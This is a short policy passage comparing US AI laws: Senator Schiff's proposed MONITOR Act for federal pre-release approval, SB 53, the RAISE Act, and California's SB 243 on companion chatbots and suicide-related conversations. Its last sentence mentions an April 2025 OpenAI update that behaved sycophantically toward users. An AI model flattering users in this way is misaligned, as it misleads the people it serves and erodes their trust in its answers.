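Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block a model it found dangerous, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the final decision to the company. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. But the regulator would need its own testers and enough time, or it could end up approving a model based on a summary of the company's rushed tests.

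More specific laws do more than these to protect American users from everyday harm. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services, and lets injured people sue. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, so a company whose general assistant also serves as a friend may dispute whether the law covers that assistant. None of the American laws described here would clearly have required OpenAI to test its April 2025 update for sycophancy before releasing it.
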